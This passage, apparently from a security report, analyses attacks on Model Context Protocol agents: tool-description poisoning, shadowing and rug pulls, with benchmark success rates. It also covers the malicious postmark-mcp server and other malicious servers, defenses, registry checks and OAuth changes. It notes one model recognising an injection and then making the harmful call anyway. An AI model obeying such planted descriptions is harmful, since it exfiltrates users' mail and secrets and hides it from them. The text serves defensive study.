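The second demonstration involved two servers. A trustworthy one could send email, and the malicious one again offered to add numbers. This time, the description of the adding tool contained a false technical rule that all email had to go to a particular address, which belonged to the attacker. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, it sent the message to the attacker. Invariant Labs calls this *shadowing*. The new recipient appeared only in the arguments of the email call. The agent didn't need to call the malicious tool, so a user who read the log would have seen only a call to the trusted email tool.

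The third attack is the *rug pull*, in which a server changes a description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs explained this attack in its post but did not run it, so there is no record of what a user would have seen. Some clients ask for approval when the user installs a server, while the description would still be harmless. Unless the client compares later versions with the first, a change will not trigger another approval request.

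Schema typing and scopes did not stop either of the attacks Invariant Labs ran. In one, the attacker had written the addition tool's schema, so a side note containing a private key was a valid argument. In the other, the malicious server needed no mail credential because the agent acted as a confused deputy, using the email server's authority on the malicious server's behalf.

An ordinary local server doesn't need the model to steal files, since its own code can already open them. Poisoned descriptions matter more with remote servers and sandboxed local ones. A remote server that adds numbers should receive only the two numbers, but a poisoned description can give it access to whatever the agent's other tools can reach.

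### What clients showed a year later

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried four kinds of tool poisoning on seven MCP clients. Five of the seven did not check the text of tool definitions before passing it to the model. The coding assistant Cline and Anthropic's command-line client displayed descriptions on their configuration pages, so a careful user could read them during setup. Cline and Claude Desktop also showed every parameter in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values, so an attacker could put stolen data beyond the visible part.

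This is still better than Cursor's April 2025 dialog, which did not show the key at all. It would make a redirected email fairly easy to spot, because an address is short enough to fit on the screen.

### MCPTox: poisoned descriptions among real tools

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of how often models follow such descriptions, using 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. For each of 1,348 test cases, they added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine tools, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded which call it produced. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool for the harmful action, and as a failure if the model called the poisoned tool itself.

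The average attack success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the instruction and continued with the user's task.

The most effective attacks changed a parameter in a call the user wanted, like the redirected email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. Descriptions with an instruction to take an extra action before some other task worked in 26.7% of cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed parameter is harder for the model to detect because the call still matches the user's request.

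MCPTox also moved instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark of attacks through tool results, into tool descriptions, where almost none worked. An instruction in a tool result is the latest thing the model has read, while a tool description is one of many. An instruction in a description seems to work only if it includes a condition for when to act and a plausible reason for acting, as the MCPTox attacks did.

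More capable models were often easier to mislead in these tests, and turning on the reasoning mode of Alibaba's Qwen3 models made them considerably more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to such models being better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

### Results on models from 2026

That pattern no longer holds for every company's models. For *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026 with 45 attack scenarios. They ran each model in 11 frameworks (libraries for building agents) and through a direct connection. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they ran the tool calls. They planted a secret and used a server that recorded incoming requests to check whether data had really left.

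| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The overall success rate was 22.9%. In most of the successful cases, the agent either sent a call containing the attacker's address or the secret, or read the planted file. The recording server received the secret in 12.1% of the successful cases. That share understates the danger, because many calls went to dummy tools on the malicious server, which recorded them without contacting the network.

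Newer Claude models did much better than older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor. Training that addresses this kind of attack probably matters more than general ability. In four of the ten cases where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

DeepSeek-R1's low rate deserves some suspicion because MCPTox had measured 70.9% for a model of the same name, though the attacks and setups differed. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't test whether the models could complete the tasks without an attack, so a model that was bad at calling tools could look resistant. The scenarios came from published techniques, which newer models may have seen in training, and weren't adapted to any particular model's weaknesses. A determined attacker might therefore succeed against Claude Fable 5 more than 0.4% of the time.

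The choice of framework made little difference. Nine of the 12 setups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the 12 checked descriptions. Huang and colleagues conclude that the client matters more than the model, but they had little basis for comparing models because they used the same one in six of their seven clients. Their clients were also finished applications, which have approval dialogs that a bare framework may lack.

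*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 types of attack on nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Descriptions that altered the user's parameters succeeded 43.0% of the time, and tools that changed their behavior after gaining trust succeeded 56.3% of the time. "Tool shadowing", which in this paper means that a malicious server registers rival tools to cover up legitimate ones, succeeded only 0.7% of the time. The Invariant Labs attack that redirected email is closer to the attacks that altered parameters.

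### What the proposed defenses catch

| Defense | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Showing full descriptions | Instructions that the user reads and recognizes | Plausible-sounding rules, text in a language the user can't read |
| Pinning by hash | Any change to the definition after approval | Instructions that were there from the start |
| Signing | Impostors, and tampering by third parties | A publisher who signs a poisoned definition |
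| Scanning | Blunt commands | Rephrased commands, and instructions in tool results |

Invariant Labs recommended showing users the tool descriptions and marking which parts the model sees. This would have exposed the adding tool, since even a layperson would find it strange for its description to mention private keys. The false rule about email addresses is harder to judge because it sounds like a technical detail. Someone who connects ten servers may also have dozens of descriptions to read.

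A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text, and it changes if the text changes even slightly. To pin a tool, the client stores the hash of its definition when the user approves it, compares it with the hash of every later version, and blocks the tool or asks for approval again if they differ. The hash needs to cover the schema and annotations as well as the description, because parameters have descriptions too. All 12 setups that Shaikh and Montaruli tested request the tool list at most once per session, so the client has to keep the hash between sessions to detect a change.

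Pinning is the most reliable of these defenses because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing an attack, but it covers only one kind of attack. It also stops harmless updates. If a server corrects its wording every week, users will soon approve changes without reading them, unless someone else reads them first, as OpenAI does for its connectors. A server can also change what its code does without changing the tool definition, as postmark-mcp did.

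A digital signature lets a client verify who published a definition and that nobody else has altered it. This would help against servers that imitate legitimate infrastructure, which succeeded 94.8% of the time in the COPEX tests. The client still has to know which publisher to expect, and a valid signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest. Signing can work well with pinning. The client could accept signed updates from a few publishers that the user's company has vetted, and ask about all other updates.

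Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple scanner that looked for encoded text, descriptions longer than 500 characters, and commands that mention tools or web addresses. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they referred to another tool on the same server. Some of the attacks it missed used another language or presented the instruction as a policy. This gap is serious because descriptions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step worked 66.0% of the time. The scanner also missed invisible characters, which matters less for now because none of the 209 attacks that used them succeeded.

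A language model can act as a more flexible scanner. Birhan and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check every tool definition when a server registered it and every tool result before it reached the agent. When descriptions altered the user's parameters, 11 of 20 attacks succeeded without the scanner and 10 of 20 with it. The scanner worked much better against some other attacks, such as servers that changed their set of tools. It did not check definitions again after registration, so a rug pull could get past it.

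Clients can also keep servers apart. The specification recommends that they distinguish between tools with the same name on different servers, for example by adding a prefix. The framework Pydantic AI rejects duplicate names, which blocked 14 of Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios before anything reached the model. Neither measure stops a tool with a unique name from describing false rules for `send_email`. To prevent that, the client would have to leave unrelated servers out of a conversation that involves email, which would be somewhat less convenient.

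### Who should check descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organizations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of LangChain, a popular framework, replied that their library should pass on information exactly as the server specifies it. Microsoft pointed out that the attacker must already control a server and that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of the MCP SDK answered the report on rug pulls by saying that protection comes from "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls".

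Microsoft's argument is reasonable for a local server without a sandbox, which can do worse than write a misleading description. It is less convincing for a remote server, because a user who trusts a company to add numbers hasn't agreed to let it redirect email. The SDK maintainers are right that a malicious server won't announce its own rug pull, but a client can detect one by comparing hashes of the tool descriptions. Reviewing calls has an advantage over every check on descriptions, because it can catch a redirected email however the attacker worded the instruction.

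## The postmark-mcp package: a malicious MCP server found in September 2025

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an MCP server that delivered its users' email, also secretly sent a copy to its developer. The server was a package on npm, the public registry from which `npx` downloads JavaScript programs. Koi described it as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

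### One added line

Postmark is a service that companies use to send receipts, password resets and newsletters. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing an MCP server on GitHub with two tools for sending email, one for listing templates and one for delivery statistics, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025). ActiveCampaign had not published the server on npm, so the name postmark-mcp was still available there. Another developer copied the code and published it under that name.

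The developer's npm account, phanpak, had 31 other packages, and the linked GitHub profile looked like that of a working software engineer in Paris. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp sent email as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put an address at the developer's own domain in the blind-copy (BCC) field of every email, where the other recipients could not see it.

The line copied only outgoing messages that users sent through this server. Some reports overstated its reach, including Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, which describes it as giving access to all emails and the ability to reset passwords. A copied password-reset email could let the developer into someone's account, but a website would normally send such emails through Postmark directly, without an AI assistant.

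### Detection and removal

Koi's monitoring software flagged version 1.0.16 because it behaved differently from earlier versions. The developer didn't answer Koi's request for an explanation but soon deleted the package from npm. Koi published its findings on September 25. The next day, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, listed postmark-mcp as malicious from version 1.0.16.

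Postmark said it had no involvement in the package and that its own service was not affected. It advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. The server needed a key to the user's Postmark account. None of the reports describes a theft of that key, but replacing it too would be prudent.

Deleting a package from npm only stops new downloads. Copies on users' computers keep running, and the host still starts any server listed in its configuration file. Every user therefore had to find out about the problem and remove the package. A company could easily miss a copy, because security scanners usually look for packages in the files of software projects, and an employee can add an MCP server to Claude Desktop without creating a project.

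### How long it ran and how many people it reached

The fifteen good versions of postmark-mcp seem to have appeared within about two days. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the developer uploaded the package on September 15 and released version 1.0.16, the first malicious version, on September 17. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) similarly advises anyone who used it since mid-September to assume exposure. Koi's report gives the impression of a more established tool. It mentions the fifteen good versions, describes the package as part of developers' daily work, and warns of assistants that copy emails to an outsider "for months".

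The download counts support the shorter history. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, and The Hacker News reported 1,643 in total. Both figures can be right if the package was about ten days old, but not if it had been downloaded 1,500 times a week for months.

If the dates are right, the developer had hardly any time to build trust, and most users probably installed version 1.0.16 from the start. The attack probably worked more because of Postmark's name than because of the package's record, although a version number like 1.0.16 may have made the package look mature. By contrast, Postmark and Koi both describe a developer who built up trust and then abused it, and *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) uses the case as an example of a rug pull.

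Koi also estimated that the package had affected about 300 organizations, and called this a guess. It built the figure as follows:

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads per week | 1,500 | npm's download count |
| Share in active use | 20% | Koi's assumption |
| Organizations affected | 300 | 20% of 1,500, with each download treated as a separate organization |
| Emails per organization per day | 10 to 50 | Koi's assumption |
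| Emails copied per day | 3,000 to 15,000 | 300 times 10 to 50 |

The true number of affected organizations could be much lower than 300. npm's download count includes repeat installations and automated downloads by mirrors and scanners, and several downloads can come from the same company. Koi did not name any affected organization. It also sells a product that blocks packages like this one and recommends it at the end of its report, so it had a reason to present the threat as large. The code itself is not in dispute. Infosecurity Magazine applied the 20% to "15,000 users", which would give 3,000 organizations instead of 300.

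### Why three of the four controls did not help

The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reported that the added line told AI agents to copy the emails. The model actually had no part in it. For the reply to Anya, it would have produced the same `send_email` call as with an honest server. The server's code would then have sent Postmark a request with one more field, shown here in simplified form:

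```json
{
  "To": "anya@example.com",
  "Bcc": "(the developer's address)",
  "Subject": "Friday",
  "TextBody": "Friday works for me."
}
```

The call was valid under the tool's schema, which does not cover what the server then sends to Postmark. The user had also properly granted the credential. Because permission to send email ordinarily includes blind copies, a narrower scope would have helped only if it limited the recipients.

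If the host asked for approval, the user saw an ordinary email to Anya, so even a careful user had no reason to refuse. Pinning the tool's definition would not have triggered a warning either, because the definition had not changed.

Only the fourth control, trust in the server, could have stopped the attack, and users trusted the wrong publisher. Semgrep pointed out that anyone who took the server from Postmark's GitHub page was safe. Users whose configuration entry specified version 1.0.15 were also safe until they updated. Comparing the npm package with Postmark's own code would have revealed the extra line. Users could find the copies in their email logs afterwards, because the BCC went through Postmark like any other address.

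### Comparison with an ordinary malicious package

Attackers had published malicious npm packages for years before MCP existed. A more typical case is node-ipc, a widely used package for communication between programs. *Stealer Backdoor Found in 3 Node-IPC Versions Targeting Developer Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in May 2026, three malicious versions were released by an account that had never published node-ipc before. When a program loaded one of them, disguised code searched the computer for 90 categories of credentials, including cloud keys, SSH keys and Claude settings. The code compressed what it found and sent it to a domain that imitated Microsoft's Azure service.

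By comparison, postmark-mcp was more limited. It did not disguise its code or search for secrets, and it took only the emails that users gave it to send. But like any local server outside a sandbox, it could have done everything that node-ipc did. npm has no separate category for MCP servers, so *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected them by searching for packages with "mcp" in their names and then checking which ones used an MCP library.

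If a company's website used an ordinary email library with the same extra line, it would also copy every message, probably including password resets. Koi argues that MCP servers are different because an assistant uses them hundreds of times without checking whether something is wrong, but this is also true of ordinary programs and the libraries they use.

MCP seems to contribute mostly through how people come to install such code. Adding a server takes a few lines in a settings file, and often no colleague reviews the change. People also want to connect services that have not yet published their own server, which leaves room for impostors. In late 2025, for example, Slack had no official MCP server, but PyPI, the Python equivalent of npm, had two unofficial packages called `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`.

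### Later malicious servers

Within a week of its first report, Koi described a second malicious server, `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server`, which let an assistant run commands on the user's computer. Its developer published it on September 6, 2025, and kept it free of obvious malware until September 30, when an update added code that opened a *reverse shell*, a connection from the user's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the user's computer. One copy of this code ran when the server started and another during installation, so even someone who installed the package only to inspect it gave the attacker access.

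Checkmarx's *NPM Malware Alert* judged that the developer had planned this from the beginning and that nobody had hijacked the account. npm removed the package, but Checkmarx warned that companies with their own caches of npm packages might still be installing it. Korolevski (2025), a researcher at the security company JFrog, then found three packages on PyPI that connected to the same attacker's address and had about 1,600 downloads in total (*3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI*). Their README stated that the server connected to a specified address on startup.

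In February 2026, the security company Socket found 19 npm packages, many with misspelled names of popular tools, that stole credentials and spread through the victim's own projects. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) explains that the packages also added a rogue MCP server to the settings of assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. The descriptions of the server's three tools instructed the model to collect SSH keys and other secrets. The attacker's code was already running on the computer, so the server was a second way to collect secrets. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) notes that this stage usually began 48 to 96 hours after infection.

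OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records that in June someone gave a package a name close to that of the official Postgres database server. When installed, the package sent the computer's name to an outside address.

The Deadbugz campaign is the clearest case of a rug pull outside a laboratory. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), published by the security company Pillar Security on August 12, is the original report. A remote server called productivity-suite offered two harmless tools for formatting and summarizing text. After a client had made three tool calls, the server returned different tool descriptions, which contained instructions for the model to look for SSH keys and cloud credentials and hide this from the user. A reviewer who tried the server only once or twice would have seen nothing unusual. Pillar confirmed the switch with harmless requests to the live server and found the same logic in the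 server's public source code.

On August 10, one GitHub account tried to spread the server by sending 23 *pull requests* (proposed changes to other people's projects) within 74 minutes. Seventeen proposed adding the server's address to a project's MCP configuration. When Pillar checked, the projects had closed 19 requests and left four open, and had merged none through GitHub's usual mechanism. Fogel's report documents a working attack and a serious attempt to distribute it, but does not identify any victims.

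### What the MCP Registry checks

The MCP project opened the MCP Registry, its official catalog of servers, on September 8, 2025, a week before postmark-mcp appeared on npm. The registry was still officially a preview in late November 2026. Model Context Protocol (2025) presented it as a single source of information about public servers that companies and marketplaces could use to build their own catalogs. The registry holds descriptions of servers and their download locations, while the code stays on npm, PyPI or elsewhere.

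The registry mainly checks the publisher's name. According to Model Context Protocol, a publisher who signs in with GitHub can use only names that start with that account's prefix, such as `io.github.alice/`. A company can instead use its web domain after proving control of it with a DNS record or a file on its website. To use an organization's GitHub name, the publisher must be an owner of the organization, not just a member.

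A second check connects the entry to the code. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* requires an npm package to contain a field with the server's registry name, so nobody can claim an existing package without being able to change it. The equivalent check for container images has had at least one gap. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* describes how versions of the registry software before 1.7.9 skipped it when the site hosting the image was limiting requests, which let a publisher list someone else's image.

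These rules would have prevented phanpak from using a name based on Postmark's domain, but not from publishing an entry called `io.github.phanpak/postmark-mcp`, which accurately identifies the publisher. A user would have had to notice the `io.github.phanpak` prefix and know that Postmark's own server would have a different one. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* also found that publishers could still use names that resemble well-known ones.

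The MCP registry doesn't check what a server's code does. Before the launch, one of its maintainers, Tadas Antanavicius, told Socket that the project would leave concerns about source code to the package registries and postpone scanning and defenses against tool poisoning. The MCP project still leaves scanning to npm, PyPI and the marketplaces that build on the registry. npm had already failed as a safeguard once, when it accepted postmark-mcp.

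The registry's maintainers remove malware when they learn of it, but they keep servers with security vulnerabilities, and the Model Context Protocol advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". When the maintainers remove a server, they mark its entry as deleted, and each marketplace decides whether to drop the server from its own catalog. Anyone who installs a server with an `npx` command from a README gets it directly from npm, without any of the registry's checks.

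## Authorization for remote MCP servers: how the specification changed from 2024 to 2026

A remote MCP server is a web service, so anyone who knows its address can send it a tool call. If the server gives access to mailboxes, it has to identify which user each call is for and check whether that user agreed. Local servers don't have this problem because the client starts them.

The November 2024 specification described connections over HTTP but had no authorization framework. Four revisions have since built one, mostly from existing OAuth standards.

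### March 2025: the MCP server issues its own tokens

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the OAuth standard. If a server requires a token and a client sends a request without one, the server returns an HTTP 401 error and the client starts an OAuth exchange.

The revision required every client to use PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). A desktop application can't keep a client secret, because every user has a copy of the program. With PKCE, the client generates a new random value for each sign-in and sends only a hash of it at the start. It sends the value itself when it exchanges the authorization code for an access token, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it.

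The Model Context Protocol's March 2025 specification gave an example in which the MCP server was also the authorization server. The specification allowed a separate authorization server, but clients looked up the sign-in addresses on the MCP server's own domain. A developer who wanted to offer three mail tools might therefore also have to run a service that signed people in and issued tokens. If the mailboxes belonged to another company, the MCP server was also an OAuth client of that company. It kept the company's token and gave the MCP client a different one.

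### June 2025: a separate authorization server

Den Delimarsky, who worked on the June 2025 revision, wrote on his blog, den.dev, that developers found it hard to write a correct authorization server but fairly easy to integrate a finished one from another company. The revision therefore made the MCP server a resource server, which checks tokens, and left issuing them to an authorization server. The same company can run both, but it doesn't have to.

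The client then needs a way to find the right authorization server. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a first connection step by step under the current rules. For the mail server, it would go like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server answers with a 401 error and the address of a metadata document.
2. The client fetches the document, which lists the authorization servers that the mail server trusts.
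3. The client fetches the authorization server's own metadata, which contains its sign-in and token addresses. If the metadata doesn't show support for PKCE, the client must stop.
4. The client identifies itself to the authorization server.
5. The client opens the user's browser at the sign-in page. The request contains the PKCE hash, the scopes and the address of the MCP server. The user signs in and approves.
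6. The client exchanges the resulting code for an access token.
7. The client repeats its original request with the token, and attaches the token to every later request.

For GPT actions, OpenAI required the sign-in page and the API to share a domain, so that a builder couldn't combine a mail provider's sign-in page with an unrelated server. MCP can't use that rule because a legitimate server may rely on another company's authorization server, so it needed a different way to stop the same attack.

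### A token that works at only one server

Suppose a user adds an MCP server that summarizes newsletters, at `https://digest.example.net/mcp`. The server's dishonest operator has written its metadata document to point to the authorization server of the user's mail provider. The user signs in on the provider's real page and approves permission to read mail. The client then sends the resulting access token to the digest server, as in a normal OAuth flow.

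If the token records only the issuer, the user and the scopes, the digest server can copy it into a request to the provider's MCP server at `https://mail.example.com/mcp`. The token is genuine, unexpired and permits reading mail, so the mail server returns the messages. The same attack could work inside a company where one sign-in service issues tokens for many servers and an attacker has taken over one of them.

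The June 2025 revision added two rules against this. The client must send a `resource` parameter, which the standard RFC 8707 defines, when it asks for approval and again when it asks for the token. The parameter's value is the address of the server that the client is about to use, in this case the digest server. An authorization server that supports the parameter then records this address in the token as its *audience*. The token's contents might look like this, in simplified form:

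```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://digest.example.net/mcp",
  "scope": "mail.read"
}
```

The second rule requires a server that receives a token to check that the token's audience is the server's own address. When the digest server sends the token to the mail server, the mail server finds the wrong address in `aud` and returns a 401 error. The digest server can't change the audience without invalidating the authorization server's signature. It also can't get the client to request a token for the mail server, because the client must include the address of the server it is connecting to in its token request.

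This protection works only if the client, the authorization server and the mail server all implement it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the parameter binds a token to a server only if the authorization server supports it. Otherwise, the token may have no audience, and the mail server must reject it unless it has another way to verify that the token was meant for it. A developer might drop this check to make the connection work, and the user would have no way to notice.

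### Why a server may not pass on the user's token

Suppose the mail server also needs to look up addresses in a separate contacts service. MCP forbids it from forwarding the token it received from the client, although that would be the easiest solution. Developers call this practice *token passthrough*.

The token's audience is the mail server, so the contacts service could accept it only by ignoring the audience. It would then also accept tokens that the digest server had collected. Model Context Protocol's November 2025 rules also describe the risk that the contacts service may trust the token as if it came from the mail server, or assume that someone else has already validated it. The service couldn't tell from the token whether the mail server, the user's client or a thief had sent the request, so its logs would be much less useful after an incident.

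The mail server must instead act as an OAuth client of the contacts service and obtain a separate token. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this kind of onward connection in 81 of the 119 servers whose sign-in they tested.

The first token doesn't limit the second token's scopes. A user may have approved only read access at the mail server, while the server holds a token that can also delete contacts. Only the server's code then prevents the deletion. The ChatGPT plugin AskTheCode had a similar gap. A server that stores such tokens for all its users is also an attractive target for attackers.

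Two linked sign-ins also create more opportunities for mistakes. Some MCP servers put the client's return address inside the `state` value, which travels through the user's browser during the second sign-in. Zhou and colleagues found seven servers that accepted an altered address, including one that managed database projects. An attacker could have changed the address in a link, persuaded a user to sign in through it and received that user's authorization code.

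### Dynamic client registration

OAuth clients normally register in advance, but the maker of an AI assistant can't do this with every MCP server. The March 2025 revision therefore recommended *dynamic client registration*, in which the client sends its name and callback addresses to a public registration endpoint and immediately receives a client ID.

Such an ID is poor evidence of who the client is. Any program can call itself "Claude" and, unless the authorization server restricts callbacks, register an address that belongs to an attacker. Zhou and colleagues describe the resulting attack on a server that gave coding assistants access to error reports:

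1. The attacker registers a client with a callback address on the attacker's own website.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the real sign-in page, with the new client ID in it.
3. The victim signs in and approves, and the authorization server sends the code to the registered callback address.
4. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the server as the victim.

PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the exchange and knows the random value. The approval page is the victim's main chance to notice, but 72 of the 119 tested servers didn't show the callback address there.

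The registration endpoints of 114 servers, 96% of those tested, accepted any callback address. The researchers tested only servers with dynamic registration, so the percentage doesn't apply to all MCP servers. Open registration is more or less meant to accept unknown clients with unknown callbacks, so the result reflects badly on the method as well as on the developers. The method was widespread, advertised by 1,118 of the 2,428 servers with OAuth.

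A related problem, known as the confused deputy problem, affects MCP servers that use one fixed client ID with an outside provider on behalf of all their clients. If the provider skips its approval page for applications the user has approved before, a newly registered malicious client could use that earlier approval to gain access. The specification requires the MCP server to ask the user to approve each dynamically registered client before contacting the provider.

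### November 2025: client IDs that are web addresses

The November 2025 revision recommended *Client ID Metadata Documents* and demoted dynamic registration to an optional fallback. The client's ID is now the address of a short document on its developer's website:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example.com/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example.com/callback"]
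}
```

The authorization server fetches the document, checks that the client ID in it matches the document's URL, and sends authorization codes only to the callback URLs it lists. An attacker can still publish a document with the same client name on another domain, but can't add a callback URL to this document without controlling `assistant.example.com`. The server can also accept only domains it trusts, or show the domain to the user.

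The method works less well for desktop applications, whose callback address is usually `localhost`, meaning the user's own computer. A malicious program on that computer can present the real assistant's document as its own ID and wait for the code at a local address, and the approval page will show the real assistant's name. Authorization servers must display the callback's hostname and should add a warning when the only callbacks are local. But legitimate desktop assistants trigger the same warning, so users will probably get used to it.

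A client that supports every method should first use an ID that its developer arranged with the server in advance, if it has one. It should then try a metadata document, then dynamic registration, and ask the user to enter the details only if none of these work. The Model Context Protocol deprecated dynamic registration in July 2026, but the project's new policy keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months.

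### Scopes on request

The November 2025 revision also set out how a client can request permissions, called scopes, as it needs them. The 401 error should list the scopes required for the current request. If it doesn't, the client asks for every scope in the server's metadata, because a general-purpose assistant usually can't judge which ones it needs. How many scopes the client first requests therefore depends mostly on the server's developer.

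Suppose the user connects the mail server with permission only to read mail, and a week later asks the assistant to reply to Anya. The mail server rejects the call to `send_email` with a 403 error that lists `mail.send` as the required scope. The client sends the user back to the authorization server to approve sending, receives a new token and repeats the call. This process, called *step-up authorization*, is more precise than requesting `read` and `write` at installation, and users can see why the assistant needs the new permission.

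Step-up only adds permissions. Under the July 2026 rules, the client should request its earlier scopes along with the new one, so that it doesn't lose permission to read when it gains permission to send. The client can therefore keep sending mail after the reply to Anya, until the grant expires or the user revokes it.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of their mail, and a stranger's message now tells the model to forward a bank statement. If the user has only approved reading, the call to `send_email` leads to an approval page for sending mail, which gives them a good opportunity to notice the attack. If they approved sending last week, no page appears. The mail server receives a genuine token with the right audience and a sufficient scope, and sends the statement.

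OAuth can't distinguish this call from the reply to Anya. Dissanayaka points out that the user consents once, but the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later. OAuth can show that a grant is valid, but it "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it."

### July 2026: checks on the authorization server

The `resource` parameter limits where a token works, but an attacker may be able to steal the authorization code before the client exchanges it for a token. This can happen when a client uses several authorization servers and one is hostile. The client starts to sign in at the hostile server, which redirects the user's browser to the mail provider's real authorization server, where the user approves. The client still treats the sign-in as the hostile server's, so it sends the mail provider's code to the attacker. PKCE may not help, because the client sends its random value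 along with the code.

To prevent this *mix-up attack*, the client must now record which authorization server it expects an answer from. The answer should include an `iss` value that identifies its issuer, and the client must compare the two before sending the code anywhere. In this example, `iss` would identify the mail provider, so the client would stop. Authorization servers don't yet have to include `iss`, and the client may continue without the check if a server neither includes it nor advertises support for it. A future revision of the specification is expected to make `iss` mandatory.

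Clients must also keep the credentials from each authorization server separate, and register again if an MCP server switches to a different authorization server. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six such refinements and notes that all were already familiar from other uses of OAuth. This probably helps companies, since they can apply tools and experience they already have.

### What remains optional

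The July 2026 rules are strict for servers that use authorization, but they don't require a server to use it.

| Rule | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The server uses authorization | Optional |
| An HTTP server that uses authorization follows MCP's rules for it | Recommended |
| The client uses PKCE and sends the `resource` parameter | Required |
| The server checks the audience and never passes on the client's token | Required |
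| The client checks `iss` when the answer includes it | Required |
| The authorization server includes `iss` | Recommended |
| The server lists the scopes a request needs, and the client asks for more when necessary | Recommended |
| Access tokens expire after a short time | Recommended |

The "required" rules apply only to implementations that follow MCP's authorization specification. *The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, overstates the change when it says the July revision "forces a move to strict OAuth 2.1 requirements". OAuth 2.1 and PKCE had been part of the specification since March 2025, and a server can still accept calls from anyone.

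Leaving authorization optional makes sense for some servers, such as one that publishes weather forecasts and doesn't need to know who is asking. The Model Context Protocol's guide strongly recommends authorization for servers that handle emails, documents or other personal data, but the specification doesn't require it.

### How many servers use OAuth

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues published the largest measurement so far. They collected 28,715 possible addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, FOFA and Shodan, and sent each one an MCP handshake. They confirmed 7,973 live servers. A manual check of 100 of these found one that wasn't an MCP server.

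| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One exception was a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The search engines may miss servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks, and the count does not reflect how many people use each server. The share of users who connect to a server with OAuth could therefore be much higher than 30%.

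*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 380 of 414 servers tested in July 2026, or 91.8%, had no OAuth. That figure is less informative because the tests excluded servers that answered the handshake with an authentication error, as many servers with properly enforced OAuth would. Padilla also found that 193 of 464 servers had disappeared three days after an earlier scan, which suggests that many deployments were short-lived.

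A server can use OAuth without following its rules. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in detail, 81 accepted sign-in requests without PKCE or with a weaker form of it, and 28 accepted an altered callback address. Servers with both flaws are especially easy to attack. On one document-management server, an attacker could change the callback address in a link, remove the PKCE hash and redeem the victim's code without knowing any secret. The 119 servers are a small and unusual group, because the researchers excluded many that they couldn't sign in to, including 316 with strict company access controls.

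### The removal of sessions

Until July 2026, a client and server began with a handshake, and a remote server could give the client a session ID to include in later requests. An operator with several machines had to send each client back to the machine that held its session, or give all the machines a shared store. The July revision removed the handshake and the session ID. Each request now contains everything needed to process it, so any machine can answer. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes this as one of the features that developers requested most, for reliability and scale.

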